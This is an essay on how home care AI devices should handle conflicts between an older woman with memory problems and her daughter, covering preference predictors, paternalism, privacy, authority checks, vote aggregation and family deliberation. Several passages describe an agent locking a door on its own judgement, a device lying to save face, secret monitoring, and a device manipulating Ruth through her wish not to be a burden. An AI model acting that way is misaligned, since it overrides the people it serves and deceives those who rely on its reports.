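A prediction about Ruth can serve as evidence that Anna or a doctor considers along with everything else they know, and that they can question or reject. It can also serve as a decision that takes effect unless somebody stops it. An accuracy of 70% could be useful for evidence but alarming for decisions, since about three in ten would go against what the person wanted.

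Suppose Anna predicts her mother Ruth's choices correctly 68% of the time and a device does so 70.6% of the time. Assume also that each question has two equally common answers, and that Anna and the device make mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time, so Anna has good reason to be more confident. When they disagree, the device is right only about 53% of the time, so letting it overrule her would hardly improve the result. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, because both would tend to miss Ruth's more surprising wishes, so their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

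Critics of the P4 similarly argue that a predictor meant to settle disputes among relatives should clearly outperform them. Earp and colleagues suggest that a less accurate predictor could still help, for example by easing the burden on relatives or giving some voice to patients who have nobody. They propose combining it with human judgement in most cases.

Relatives also seem to want to make the decision themselves, with the prediction as evidence. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported a tool that predicts the patient's preferences, but a common view was that they, not those preferences, should determine how decisions were made. The other five wouldn't use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. Leaving the decision to relatives keeps the prediction as evidence, but it also lets them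 ignore good evidence about what the patient wanted.

A legal duty to consider the prediction could limit that freedom. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors in best-interests decisions as well. This would fit the English Act fairly easily, since Anna already has to consider her mother's wishes and values, as far as she can reasonably find them out. She would have to take a credible prediction seriously but could still decide against it.

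Keeping a prediction separate from the decision is harder when nobody is there to weigh the evidence. NUS Medicine, at the National University of Singapore, is extending the prototype partly to help people who are ageing alone. If a hospital has a prediction but no relative to ring, busy staff may simply follow the prediction. English law provides an independent advocate for some patients without family or friends when doctors propose serious treatment, and a predictor could give that advocate some evidence of what the patient would want.

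On Tuesday evening, the device can show Anna what her mother said in the spring, on Monday and that evening, with the dates, and keep the slot until Ruth can discuss it on Wednesday morning. It doesn't need to predict what Ruth would want.

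## Should the device follow the user or the caretaker when they disagree?

On Wednesday morning Ruth is clear-headed. She correctly explains what the memory clinic is for and tells the device she still doesn't want to go. Her daughter Anna tells it to keep the appointment. Nobody now has good grounds to think Ruth can't make this decision, so the device has to choose whose instruction to follow.

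Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results of a poll about a similar conflict, run by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too ill to fetch things for herself, orders her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In the other, a severely obese man recovering from a stroke asks for junk food.

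In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said a robot belonging to someone else should never obey. But when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should matter, people split evenly.

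The poll had 325 responses from people who chose to take part, so it is a poor guide to public opinion. The mismatch between the answers may arise because some respondents treated ownership as a clue to the robot's purpose and what Emma had agreed to. If a hospital sends a robot home with her, it is there to treat her, and she presumably accepted it on those terms. Others proposed compromises in their comments. One suggested that the robot should refuse a few times and then obey, and another that the patient and the doctor should program it together.

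### Four rules for choosing between them

Anna bought the device, so if it obeyed its owner, it would keep the clinic appointment. Ownership gives Anna some rights, such as selling the device or not renewing its subscription. But someone who gives her mother a telephone doesn't get to choose whom her mother calls. The Open Roboethics Initiative also mentioned insurance companies as possible owners, and under this rule an insurer that lent Emma a robot would decide what she drank.

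An owner has a better claim to limit what the device helps with than to have it interfere with what the user does without it. If Anna won't let the device order sherry, Ruth can ring the shop herself, and she is no worse off than before the device arrived. If the device cancels an order that Ruth placed by phone, it takes away something she had. The difference is small for Emma. She can't fetch a glass herself, so a robot that declines to help her effectively stops her from drinking.

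Having the device always obey its user is plausible only for the user's own affairs. Under that rule it would cancel Ruth's visit, which seems right. But if Ruth told it to put Anna down to drive her to the market every Tuesday, and Anna, who works on Tuesdays, refused, the device would fill Anna's calendar against her will. The two women may also disagree about which affairs are Ruth's own. Anna might say that her mother's memory is partly her business, since she is the one Ruth rings at work to ask what day it is.

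The device could instead follow whoever bears the responsibility. Anna would have to take time off if Ruth's memory got worse, but Ruth would have to live with the illness, so it is unclear whom this rule favours. It also penalises people for accepting help, because the more Anna did for her mother, the more Anna could decide. That would give Ruth a reason to hide whatever she could no longer manage.

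Finally, the device could follow whoever is right about what is good for Ruth. Neither woman knows yet whether the visit would help, so in practice the device would be following its own estimate. Even if Anna turned out to be right, that wouldn't show that she had the authority to decide.

| The device follows | Ruth cancels the clinic and Anna objects | Ruth commits Anna to driving and Anna objects |
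|---|---|---|
| The owner | It keeps the visit because Anna paid for the device. | It leaves Anna's Tuesdays free, but only because she paid. |
| The user | It cancels the visit. | It fills Anna's Tuesdays. |
| Whoever bears responsibility | It depends on which consequences count. | It leaves Anna's Tuesdays free. |
| Whoever is right about Ruth's good | It does whatever it judges best for Ruth. | It fills Anna's Tuesdays if the outings would do Ruth good. |

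None of these rules handles both disputes well. Asking whose life a decision mainly concerns works better, because it gives Ruth the say over the clinic and Anna the say over her Tuesdays. Some decisions will still concern both of them about equally, such as whether Ruth moves in with Anna.

### Reasons to refuse what someone asks for

Anna might accept that the clinic is her mother's business and still argue that the device should refuse this request. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, lists four grounds on which a carer or machine might deny someone what they apparently want. He points out that a machine that simply learned a compulsive gambler's goals from the gambler's behaviour would enable the gambling.

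One reason to follow the caretaker is that caretakers have goals of their own. A parent who doesn't want a child electrocuted will stop the child from putting metal in a socket, whatever the child wants. Christian sees something similar when a language model declines to help build a bomb, because its training reflects what other people want. Anna understandably doesn't want to watch her mother decline, but that is Anna's own goal. Such goals are a strong reason to override a user whose request endangers other people, but skipping a memory clinic doesn't endanger anyone else.

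A carer can also argue that the person will later agree with them. Adults may be grateful that their parents limited how many sweets they ate. Ruth might likewise wish next year that she had gone to the clinic, but she might also be glad she avoided months of frightening tests. The argument is more persuasive for children because people expect their judgement to improve as they grow up.

People's goals sometimes conflict, and a caretaker may then try to serve the "higher" ones. Ruth wants to keep living in her own house, and the device should remind her that the clinic might help her do that. But if she has considered this and still refuses to go, anyone who insists is ranking her goals for her.

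The remaining ground is an objective idea of well-being. Christian cites research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge showing that wanting and liking are separate systems in the brain, so people can want things they don't enjoy. This might support refusing Emma a drink, since addiction can produce this kind of wanting. The research has little bearing on Anna's case, because dreading a clinic is not a craving.

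Refusing Ruth's request for the sake of her future self, her higher goals or her well-being is paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's wishes for that person's own good. The usual objection is that adults who understand a decision are entitled to make it, even badly. Defenders reply with cases like Emma's, where the person may not endorse her own request. If Emma told the robot while sober never to bring her alcohol, its refusal would at least carry out one of her own wishes, which it wouldn't do if the instruction came only from her doctor.

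Disability scholars add a more specific objection, which *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) applies to robots. The paper defines ableist paternalism as well-meant interference based on the assumption that people need help just because they are disabled. In its example, María lives alone and has recently had a stroke that affected her memory, vision and balance. She has refused a visiting nurse. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it.

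Ghosh and colleagues think the robot would be paternalistic just by being there if Matthew imposed it, and again each time it alerted him without María's consent. This view draws attention to decisions made long before any particular refusal, such as what the designers thought a disabled person needed. Ghosh and colleagues accept that carers sometimes have to override a person with dementia for safety. They want María and Matthew to decide together. They ask what should happen if the two can't agree, but don't answer.

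Anna can apply their objection by asking whether she would expect a device to overrule a healthy woman of 50 who skipped a medical appointment. If she wouldn't, her only reason for overruling Ruth is Ruth's poor memory, and on Wednesday morning Ruth understands the choice despite it.

### A program that weighs the duties

*EthEl* (2008) describes a medication-reminder system built by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. The system tries to balance a patient's wishes against her welfare as it decides when to remind her about a dose and, if she refuses it, when to notify an overseer, who would usually be a doctor.

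For each medicine, the overseer enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters how much good the medicine could do and how soon the patient would lose that benefit. EthEl then weighs the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Respect for autonomy counts against notifying anyone, while the other two duties count for more the longer the patient goes without a dose. At any moment, EthEl either waits, reminds the patient or notifies the overseer.

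The Andersons gave a learning program example cases with agreed answers, and it derived a rule for balancing the duties. Roughly, the rule lets the system go against a patient's wishes if respecting them would allow harm or lose a large benefit, but not if only a small benefit would be lost.

To simplify, suppose that the harm from missing Ruth's heart tablet rises steadily from 0 to 2 over eight hours, and that the system messages her doctor when the harm reaches 1. If she refuses the tablet at nine in the morning, the doctor gets a message at one in the afternoon. If the same harm took two days to develop, the message would go out after 24 hours. If the tablet were a vitamin that she could safely miss, the system would never message the doctor.

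The system never makes Ruth take the tablet, but she loses some of her control over who knows whether she took it. This is a much smaller intrusion than crushing the tablet into her food. However, the system's inputs don't include her reason for refusing. If the tablet makes her dizzy, she may be right to refuse it, and asking her would reveal that sooner than waiting for a timer to run out.

Who receives the message also matters. A doctor might ring Ruth and change the prescription, whereas Anna might take over the tablets altogether. The method suits medicines better than visits to the memory clinic. The harm from missing one visit would be slow and uncertain, so whoever entered the numbers would largely decide whether anyone was told this week or next year.

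### What older people and their caretakers want

In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each made up of an older adult with memory problems and a relative who looked after them. The researchers showed participants storyboards about agents in family situations. In one, a man with memory loss tries to leave the house while his wife is at the shops, and the agent locks the door and messages her.

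The healthy participants wanted an agent that did only what they told it. One 80-year-old woman liked the idea that it would simply report what had happened, "as opposed to a son who might be trying to take away your freedom". The caretakers wanted control for themselves because they felt ultimately responsible, though one husband thought a sufficiently intelligent agent should take part in decisions.

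Older adults with memory problems hoped for a more active agent, one that knew them well and would speak up for them when they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman wanted the agent included in her legal papers, much like a will, so that it could help carry out her wishes about her last days. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that people fear their relatives won't know what they want or won't act on it.

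Another participant described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid to object in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought an agent could object on her behalf, because the son could then be angry with the agent instead of his mother. A second story supports the idea that outsiders can say things relatives find impossible to say. A woman of 92 kept driving after knocking off about four wing mirrors, and her children said nothing. She stopped only when a mechanic refused to inspect her car.

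But the mechanic didn't work for the family, whereas Anna set up Ruth's device and can change its settings if it argues for cancelling the clinic. An advocate needs some protection from the person it may have to argue against, so Ruth should at least have to agree before Anna can change how the device represents her.

Nine pairs is a very small sample, and everyone was reacting to imagined situations. The older adults with memory problems also took part alongside their caretakers, which may have discouraged them from complaining. Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, avoided most of this problem by separately interviewing 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany. They asked about a GPS bracelet, an aid for getting dressed and a system that detects negative emotions.

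Both groups thought such devices could make people with dementia safer and more independent. They also worried about lost privacy and patronising technology, and their views of a device depended heavily on its purpose and who would use it. One version of the bracelet continuously sent the wearer's location to the caretaker, while the other sent an alert only if the wearer left a set area. With the second version, Anna would get no information about Ruth's walk to the greengrocer and back if Ruth stayed inside that area. Ruth and Anna might agree on that version even if they disagreed about "tracking".

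### Whom the agent should work for

In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), Chang, Lee and colleagues had used the same method to ask directly whom an agent should work for. They spoke to 18 healthy older adults and to 10 in the early stages of cognitive decline, together with their caretakers. Participants expected the agent to begin by working for the older person and to shift gradually towards the caretakers as the decline progressed. Those with children expected it to shift to their children, while those without imagined a closer relationship with the agent and were more willing to hand control to it.

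The healthy participants wanted the agent to decide as they would. Those in decline were more worried about being a burden and preferred it to decide as their caretakers would.

One person could easily want both an advocate and not to be a burden, though the two wishes seem to conflict. Ruth might be glad for the device to arrange her prescriptions in whatever way is easiest for Anna, and still want it to speak up for her if Anna proposed selling the house. The wish not to be a burden is also easy to exploit. If the device responds to every disagreement between them by reminding Ruth how much Anna worries, Ruth may give way on things that matter to her.

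A gradual shift is hard to put into practice because the device must either cancel the visit or keep it, and can't do 60% of what Anna wants. Ruth's ability to decide can also vary between decisions and from day to day. It makes more sense to transfer matters one at a time. Ruth might hand over her bills this year and her medicines later, while still deciding where she lives. She would have to know about each transfer, or she might go on confiding in a device that no longer worked for her. The 2024 researchers say future work should address what should trigger a shift and how to signal it to everyone involved.

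### Secrets and shared homes

A device that works for two people also learns things that one of them may want to keep from the other. In the 2025 storyboard study, a 71-year-old woman with memory problems pointed out that her children could ask the agent how she had been driving, and that it could "rat you out". Caretakers also wanted to keep some things private. One man who had looked after his father said he would not have wanted an agent to tell anyone else that his father could no longer manage his money.

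*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025) reports interviews with ten pairs of older adults in cognitive decline and their caretakers. The older adults kept some control by choosing which helper did which task, and by not telling their adult children about some of the care they received. Many had also given up some everyday tasks to spare their caretakers, although this made their own lives worse.

Ruth would lose one of her ways of managing her family if the device reported everything to Anna, but if it reported nothing, Anna might never learn that her mother had stopped cooking because she didn't like to ask for a lift to the shops. The device could raise the shopping problem with Ruth first and suggest a small request. The study describes "piggybacking", in which people combine overlapping errands. Ruth might find it easier to ask a neighbour who is already going to the supermarket to bring back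 her vegetables than to ask for a lift.

The device can also reveal a secret by refusing to answer. If it answers Anna's questions freely on most days but says "I can't discuss that" after Ruth has had a fall, Anna can infer that something happened. To keep the secret, the device would have to decline every question about falls, even when Ruth hadn't fallen.

Lying would avoid this problem. Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2018), in *Respectful Things*, suggest that a device might lie to help its owner save face. That might be harmless if Ruth forgot a neighbour's name. But if Anna discovers that the device lied to her about a fall, she can no longer rely on it when it says her mother is well.

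Secrecy is harder to justify when other people are at risk. In one storyboard, a woman with memory problems tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-time mistake. The agent interrupts to say that she also veered onto the shoulder and almost missed a stop sign that week. She may well feel betrayed, but other drivers can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. The agent could have first raised the errors with her privately and given her a chance to tell her son herself.

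Anna might want the device to report to her without telling Ruth. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) cites research in which older adults wanted to be able to switch an agent off and to oversee what it shared about them. Secret monitoring is worse than Ruth's silence about a fall, because the device is watching Ruth in her own home and she can't object to reports she doesn't know about.

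The question gets harder when more people are involved. Van Kleek and colleagues imagine a family that buys a device for a house they share with tenants. If the device ignores a tenant who asks it to stop playing loud music, it interferes with the tenant's equal right to use the common rooms. If the landlord owns the device, it could collect information about everyone who lives there. The researchers argue that anyone who shares a space with a device is owed a basic level of respect that outranks the owner's claims.

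This supports Ruth, who lives with the device, against Anna, who owns it and lives elsewhere. It also protects a friend who comes to lunch and doesn't want the device to record her. But it can't mean that everyone in the room has equal control, since a tenant who is allowed to turn the music down shouldn't be able to read the family's messages. An's review of conversational agents for older adults' health found no studies of the agents' wider social effects in places such as nursing homes, so there is little evidence about what would work there.

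### When the user refuses the device itself

Ruth could end the argument by telling Anna to take the device away. In *Informal carers' experience of assistive technology use in dementia care at home*, Sriram, Jenkinson and Peters (2019) reviewed 56 publications on family carers and noted that carers can often suggest a device and decide who uses it. The person with dementia may therefore first see the device when it is already in the kitchen.

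Palmdorf, Gruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting assistive technologies for the support and care of people*, spoke to 38 people in Germany to study how people with mild dementia and those close to them weigh up such devices. The wish to stay independent was a main reason for accepting a device, and stress or fear was a reason for rejecting one. One person with dementia thought it would be frightening if a clock suddenly announced that everything was all right. Relatives often rated the person's ability to handle technology lower than the person did. The researchers frequently couldn't tell whether a view had come from the person or a relative, because families repeated and reinforced one another's accounts. So if Anna reports that her mother agreed to the device, even the two of them may find it hard to tell whose idea it was.

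Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, advises care professionals to start by accepting a "no". If they and the family agree that they can't leave it there, he lists eight ways to influence the person, from the mildest to the most forceful. Applied to Ruth's device, they might look like this:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
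| Personalised information | Explain in a few plain words what the device records and who sees it. |
| Rephrasing the question | Ask, "It's only a trial, don't you want to try it?" |
| Rational persuasion | Point out that it can call for help if she falls. |
| Nudging | Put it beside the radio and present it as something everyone has. |
| Incentive | Promise her a trip to the garden centre once it is working. |
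| Appeal to authority | Tell her that the doctor wants her to have it. |
| Deception | Tell her it is only a clock. |
| Coercion | Leave it running where she can't reach the plug. |

Nordgren thinks that information, rephrasing and persuasion fully respect a person's autonomy. That seems too strong a claim about rephrasing. Asking "Don't you want to try it?" pushes Ruth towards "yes", so that answer is weak evidence that she wants the device.

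His main argument is that carers should put less pressure on people to accept devices than to accept food, washing and medicine, because those are essential and a device is usually only a useful extra. He also notes that someone who refuses a shower has probably washed all her life, which is some evidence of what she values. Ruth has no such history with home assistants, so Anna can't claim to be defending her mother's old habits. The case for persuasion is stronger if the device is Ruth's only way to get help after a fall, but Anna should first see whether a simple alarm button would do.

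Many healthy people in the 2025 storyboard study feared that accepting an agent would make them more likely to develop dementia. They also expected that, if their cognition did decline, the agent would already have learned a lot about them. Chang and colleagues suggest introducing agents earlier in life for ordinary jobs such as managing a family's schedule. If Ruth had started using one then, she could have settled what Anna may see and change while nobody doubted her judgement. But the device would also have collected years of information about her for a purpose she might later reject.

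### Checking authority for each action

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, propose software that doesn't have to serve one person in everything. A model suggests an action, and fixed rules then check whether the agent has the authority to carry it out. Leaving aside a further condition on risk, the permitted actions are

$$\mathcal{F} = \{a : C(a)\,R(a)\,P(a)\,Q(a) = 1\}$$

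$C$ is 1 if the person's consent covers action $a$ and 0 if not. $R$, $P$ and $Q$ are also 1 or 0, depending on the roles of the people involved ($R$), the type of action and any approval it needs ($P$), and the quality of the data ($Q$). The formula multiplies all four, so one failed check rules the action out. The software then ranks the remaining actions by their expected benefit, minus penalties for harm, extra work and uncertainty. No expected benefit can make up for missing consent, whereas in EthEl enough expected harm can outweigh a patient's autonomy.

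The agent's authority also depends on the class of action:

| Class | What the agent may do | Example for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe and record | It notes that no tablet has left the dispenser. |
| A1 | Suggest or explain | It suggests reviewing why she often misses the evening dose. |
| A2 | Take a reversible step authorised in advance | It gives her a reminder she has agreed to. |
| A3 | Share a summary or start a professional review, once a named person approves | It asks for approval before sending her doctor a summary. |
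| A4 | Nothing on its own | It can't change her medicine, diagnose her or restrain her. |

An agent built this way couldn't lock the front door on its own judgement, as the one in the storyboard did. It also couldn't treat a missing dispenser record as proof that Ruth missed her tablet, because she may have taken it elsewhere or the dispenser may be faulty. If she has withdrawn her consent to contact with Anna, the rules block the message and the agent uses another approved route. Anna can still report a concern, which somebody must then review, but her report can't change anyone's permissions. Medda and Gong add that being available doesn't by itself give a relative authority.

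Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted situations, including withdrawn consent, outdated instructions and services that failed to respond, and it handled all of them correctly. A simple alarm system handled 2, and a planner without memory or authority checks handled 1. With only its authority checks removed, the design handled 13 and attempted five actions that broke the rules. But Medda and Gong wrote both the situations and the software, and the test involved no patients and no language model. The test shows that the rules work as intended in these cases, and they do not claim that the design improves anyone's care.

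The checks also depend on a record of who may decide what, and somebody has to write it. If the record gives Ruth control over her own appointments, the device cancels the clinic visit on Wednesday and tells Anna that she can raise her concern with her mother. But suppose that on Tuesday evening, when Ruth kept asking what day it was, she removed Anna's access to her medical information, and Anna wants it restored. They then disagree about the record itself, and the device has no other source to check.

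## Should the people affected settle the matter by talking it through?

Ruth and Anna could discuss who should see Ruth's medical information, perhaps with a nurse from the memory clinic, and then tell the device their decision. Deliberation like this, in which people give one another reasons and are open to changing their minds before they decide, could easily take an afternoon. The device would need only a moment for aggregation, which combines people's wishes by a formula or vote.

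### Why the device can't simply add up wishes

Suppose Ruth, Anna and the nurse each have one vote on the clinic visit. They can go ahead with it, postpone it or cancel it, and they rank these options differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Cancel | Postpone | Go |
| Anna | Go | Cancel | Postpone |
| Nurse | Postpone | Go | Cancel |

Anna ranks postponing last because she expects her mother to keep putting the visit off, and she would rather have a clear "no". Whatever the device does, two of the three people would prefer something else, because Ruth and Anna prefer cancelling to postponing, Ruth and the nurse prefer postponing to going, and Anna and the nurse prefer going to cancelling.

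The device could hold two votes, first between two options and then between the winner and the third option. But the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the result. For example, going wins if the first vote is between cancelling and postponing, but cancelling wins if the first vote is between postponing and going.

Asking how strongly people feel doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose they score each option from 0 to 10:

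| | Cancel | Postpone | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Anna | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Nurse | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Total if Ruth counts double | 24 | 22 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Going has the highest total. Cancelling wins if Ruth counts double, which seems reasonable since it is her memory. Postponing wins if the device tries to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

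Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that seems to support using totals. Suppose that each person's preferences and the system's all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Harsanyi proved that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Ruth's 10 may not mean the same as Anna's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing how much an outcome matters to different people requires a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide.

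Language models tend to choose a rule for combining people's preferences without saying so. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models two people's ratings of five options. In 1,200 cases, the option with the highest total rating was not the best one for the less satisfied person. When simply asked for a joint recommendation, the models picked an option in 93–98% of these cases. When told that the users would decide how to trade off their wishes, the models almost never picked one, and instead explained which rule led to which option and asked which to use.

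When the prompt let the models choose the approach, they always picked an option, but they often disagreed. On invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 79% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 53%. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. So if Ruth and Anna let the device decide how to combine their wishes, the result may depend on which model the maker uses.

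Du's results suggest that a maker can add a short instruction to stop a model from silently choosing the rule. But in the tests, one of the two users wrote the request, so a model that asked "the user" asked only one of them. If Anna typed the request, she would choose the rule for both of them.

### Why people might exaggerate

The assistance game described earlier has one person, who has no reason to mislead a device that shares her goal. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a version with several people. Each person $i$ has a private reward function $R_i$ and cares only about their own reward. The device tries to maximise the total, $R_1 + \dots + R_N$, so it no longer shares anyone's goal exactly.

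In the table of scores, going beats postponing by 18 to 17. If Ruth claims that postponing is worth 7 to her instead of 5, its total rises to 19 and she avoids the visit. If Anna expects this, she can lower her own score for postponing from 3 to 0. Its total then falls to 16 and going wins again, but the device is now relying on false scores from both women.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their wishes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this as a basic requirement, but it is very hard to meet. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people can have any preferences at all, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either limit the result to two options or let one person decide.

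If one person decides, everyone else may hate the choice, and if there are only two options, both may be nearly worthless. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from the feedback of $k$ people. They proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or a third with three people.

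They also found a partial remedy, which is to use the median of people's estimated preferences. Suppose Ruth wants the heating at 22 degrees, Anna wants 18 and a visiting friend wants 20. If Anna claims to want 10, she pulls the average down from 20 to about 17, but the median stays at 20. Under some extra assumptions, using the median leaves people little reason to lie and approaches the best result as the number of people and the amount of feedback grow. A household has too few people to benefit from that growth. The method also works only if the options lie along a scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The three clinic options can't be ordered that way, because the middle option would have to be nobody's last choice, and each of the three is someone's last choice.

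Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from what people do when their actions also affect them directly. Each person then maximises

$$\beta R_i(\text{own action}) + \mathbb{E}[R_i(\text{device's action})]$$

where $\beta$ is how much the direct effect matters to them. Ruth could exaggerate how much she hates the cold by turning the heating up to 26, but she would have to sit in the heat. If $\beta$ is large enough, nobody gains by pretending. In a simple vote with three people and three options, people could gain by pretending for a third of possible preferences if pretending had no direct effect, and for a ninth if $\beta$ was 1.

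Anna can tell the device whatever she likes about how much she would worry if her mother skipped the clinic. In a conversation, though, she has to explain herself to people who know her, which gives some protection against exaggeration.

### What discussion can add

A vote takes people's wishes as they are, but reasons can change them. Suppose the nurse tells Anna that the clinic can fix a firm date three weeks from now and send someone to the house. Anna may then prefer postponing to cancelling, since her worry was that the visit would never happen. If she does, the cycle ends, because she and the nurse both prefer postponing to cancelling, and Ruth and the nurse still prefer postponing to going.

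Anna might also learn how frightened her mother is and decide that an early diagnosis matters less than she thought. Ruth might realise while talking that she dreads the waiting room more than the tests. The device couldn't have found that wish by asking her on Tuesday. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989) likewise argues that public deliberation shapes citizens' interests as well as expressing them. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes Cohen's ideal, in which people justify the terms of their association through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

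The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) gave discussion an even larger role. In *Communicative Ethics*, he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it in a discussion decided only by reasons, or what he calls "the unforced force of the better argument". All of them must be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests if the norm were generally followed.

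In his view, people can't reliably carry out this test alone. Each must consider the norm from everyone else's point of view, and in a society with many ways of life, nobody can safely assume that others see things as they do. The same worry applies to a device that simulates the family's discussion and announces the result. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that collects users' own preferences and arguments, then calculates which option to choose. This takes their reasons into account, but the robot weighs them, and Ruth and Anna need not hear each other's.

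People may also accept a result more readily if they helped to shape it. Habermas writes that people who reach such an agreement see themselves as having made the norms they must follow. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Lafont describes the democratic version of this ideal, in which those who live under a law decide what is for their benefit. Ruth might happily follow a rule against cancelling medical visits after supper if she had proposed it, but resent it if she found it in Anna's settings.

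But these theories are less helpful for a single clinic visit than they look. Habermas's principle is about general norms. He treats questions about how to live one's own life separately, and how much Ruth wants to know about her memory seems to be one of them. He also warns that agreement doesn't lead directly to action, so Ruth could sincerely agree to go and still refuse to get into the taxi. Cohen's model falls back on majority voting when people can't agree, which could return the family to the cycle.

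### Agreeing on the device's role

Some of these difficulties disappear if people negotiate norms for an AI system's social role instead of deciding each case, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. They tentatively suggest that a general assistant should admit what it doesn't know about a person's preferences and not pretend to know the right answer to a hard choice. They also suggest that it should let a person's values change without manipulating them, and that it should respect other people. Under these norms, the device could help Ruth arrange outings but couldn't fill Anna's Tuesdays without asking her.

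People may find it easier to agree on norms than on outcomes. Ruth and Anna might both accept that the device shouldn't tell relatives about a person's health without permission, Ruth because she values her privacy and Anna because she has secrets of her own, even if they disagree about how much privacy is worth compared with safety. Self-interested device makers can also accept such norms if everyone benefits from them, but none has much incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially.

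People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow the norms that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. People wouldn't have to negotiate, but someone would have to guess the result, and in Ruth's house that would be the device or its maker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that when a system hardly affects anyone but its user, each person can use their own system. Anna could have an assistant that works for her, while Ruth's works for Ruth. That would settle many disputes about calendars, but not whether Anna's assistant may see Ruth's medical information.

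It is also unclear what makes an agreement fair. On one view, an agreement is fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. On a more demanding view, the norms need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. A family's starting point may not be fair, because Anna can take the device away and Ruth may have come to depend on it.

### How a family could do it

A family could agree on standing rules when it gets the device, and meet again only when the rules don't cover a case. In the storyboard study of older adults and their caretakers, one participant wanted the family to meet before anyone instructed the agent. Rules made in advance take less time overall, and people may accept them more easily before they know which side of a dispute they will be on. Some rules don't need a meeting, because Ruth can decide for herself how much help to get. *Plural Voices, Single Agent*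 (2025), which describes an assistant for shared homes, quotes an older adult who wanted that choice, including the option of getting only reminders.

But standing rules can't anticipate everything. On Tuesday evening, when she was confused, Ruth removed Anna's access to her medical information. The device should first ask Ruth on Wednesday morning whether she meant it. Suppose she says yes, and Anna replies that she can't safely order her mother's medicines without seeing the prescriptions. They could discuss this using the following procedure.

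1. The device proposes a discussion when people give it incompatible instructions and its record of who may decide doesn't settle the matter, or when someone disputes the record. Disagreement alone isn't enough. If Ruth cancels an appointment that is hers to cancel, the device cancels it even if Anna objects.
2. It invites Ruth and Anna, and lets Ruth bring someone she trusts. The nurse can explain what Anna needs to know to order medicines safely, but has no vote.
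3. It tells everyone what the dispute is about, without revealing anything they aren't already allowed to know. Anna learns that her access is off. She doesn't learn what is in the records.
4. Until they decide, it takes whichever course is easiest to reverse and tells them so. It keeps Anna's access off, because it can restore access later but can't make her forget what she has read. The pharmacy can handle this week's order.
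5. It sets a date for a decision and states in advance what will happen if they don't reach one.
6. It reads the result back to each of them, corrects any mistakes, and records what they decided, who objected and when the decision expires.
7. Anyone the decision affects can ask to reopen it if something has changed. Ruth can withdraw consent to share her own information at any time.

Ruth and Anna might agree that Anna can see the list of prescriptions but not the doctors' notes, an option that a vote on "access or no access" would not include.

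For the third step, the device needs fixed limits on what it discloses. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats these limits as hard constraints, so an agent isn't allowed to reveal one user's private information to another even if doing so would give a better overall result. The paper tests whether agents follow prewritten rules about authority and access, and leaves more general ways of combining people's preferences to later work.

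The temporary arrangement in the fourth step gives one side a reason to stall. While Anna's access is off, Ruth can get what she wants by avoiding the conversation. This seems acceptable when the dispute is about Ruth's own medical information, but it would be unfair in a dispute over a shared laundry room, where a person who already had every Saturday slot could keep them for months by delaying. The fallback in the fifth step should therefore depend on what the dispute is about, rather than always continuing the temporary arrangement.

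### What happens when families meet

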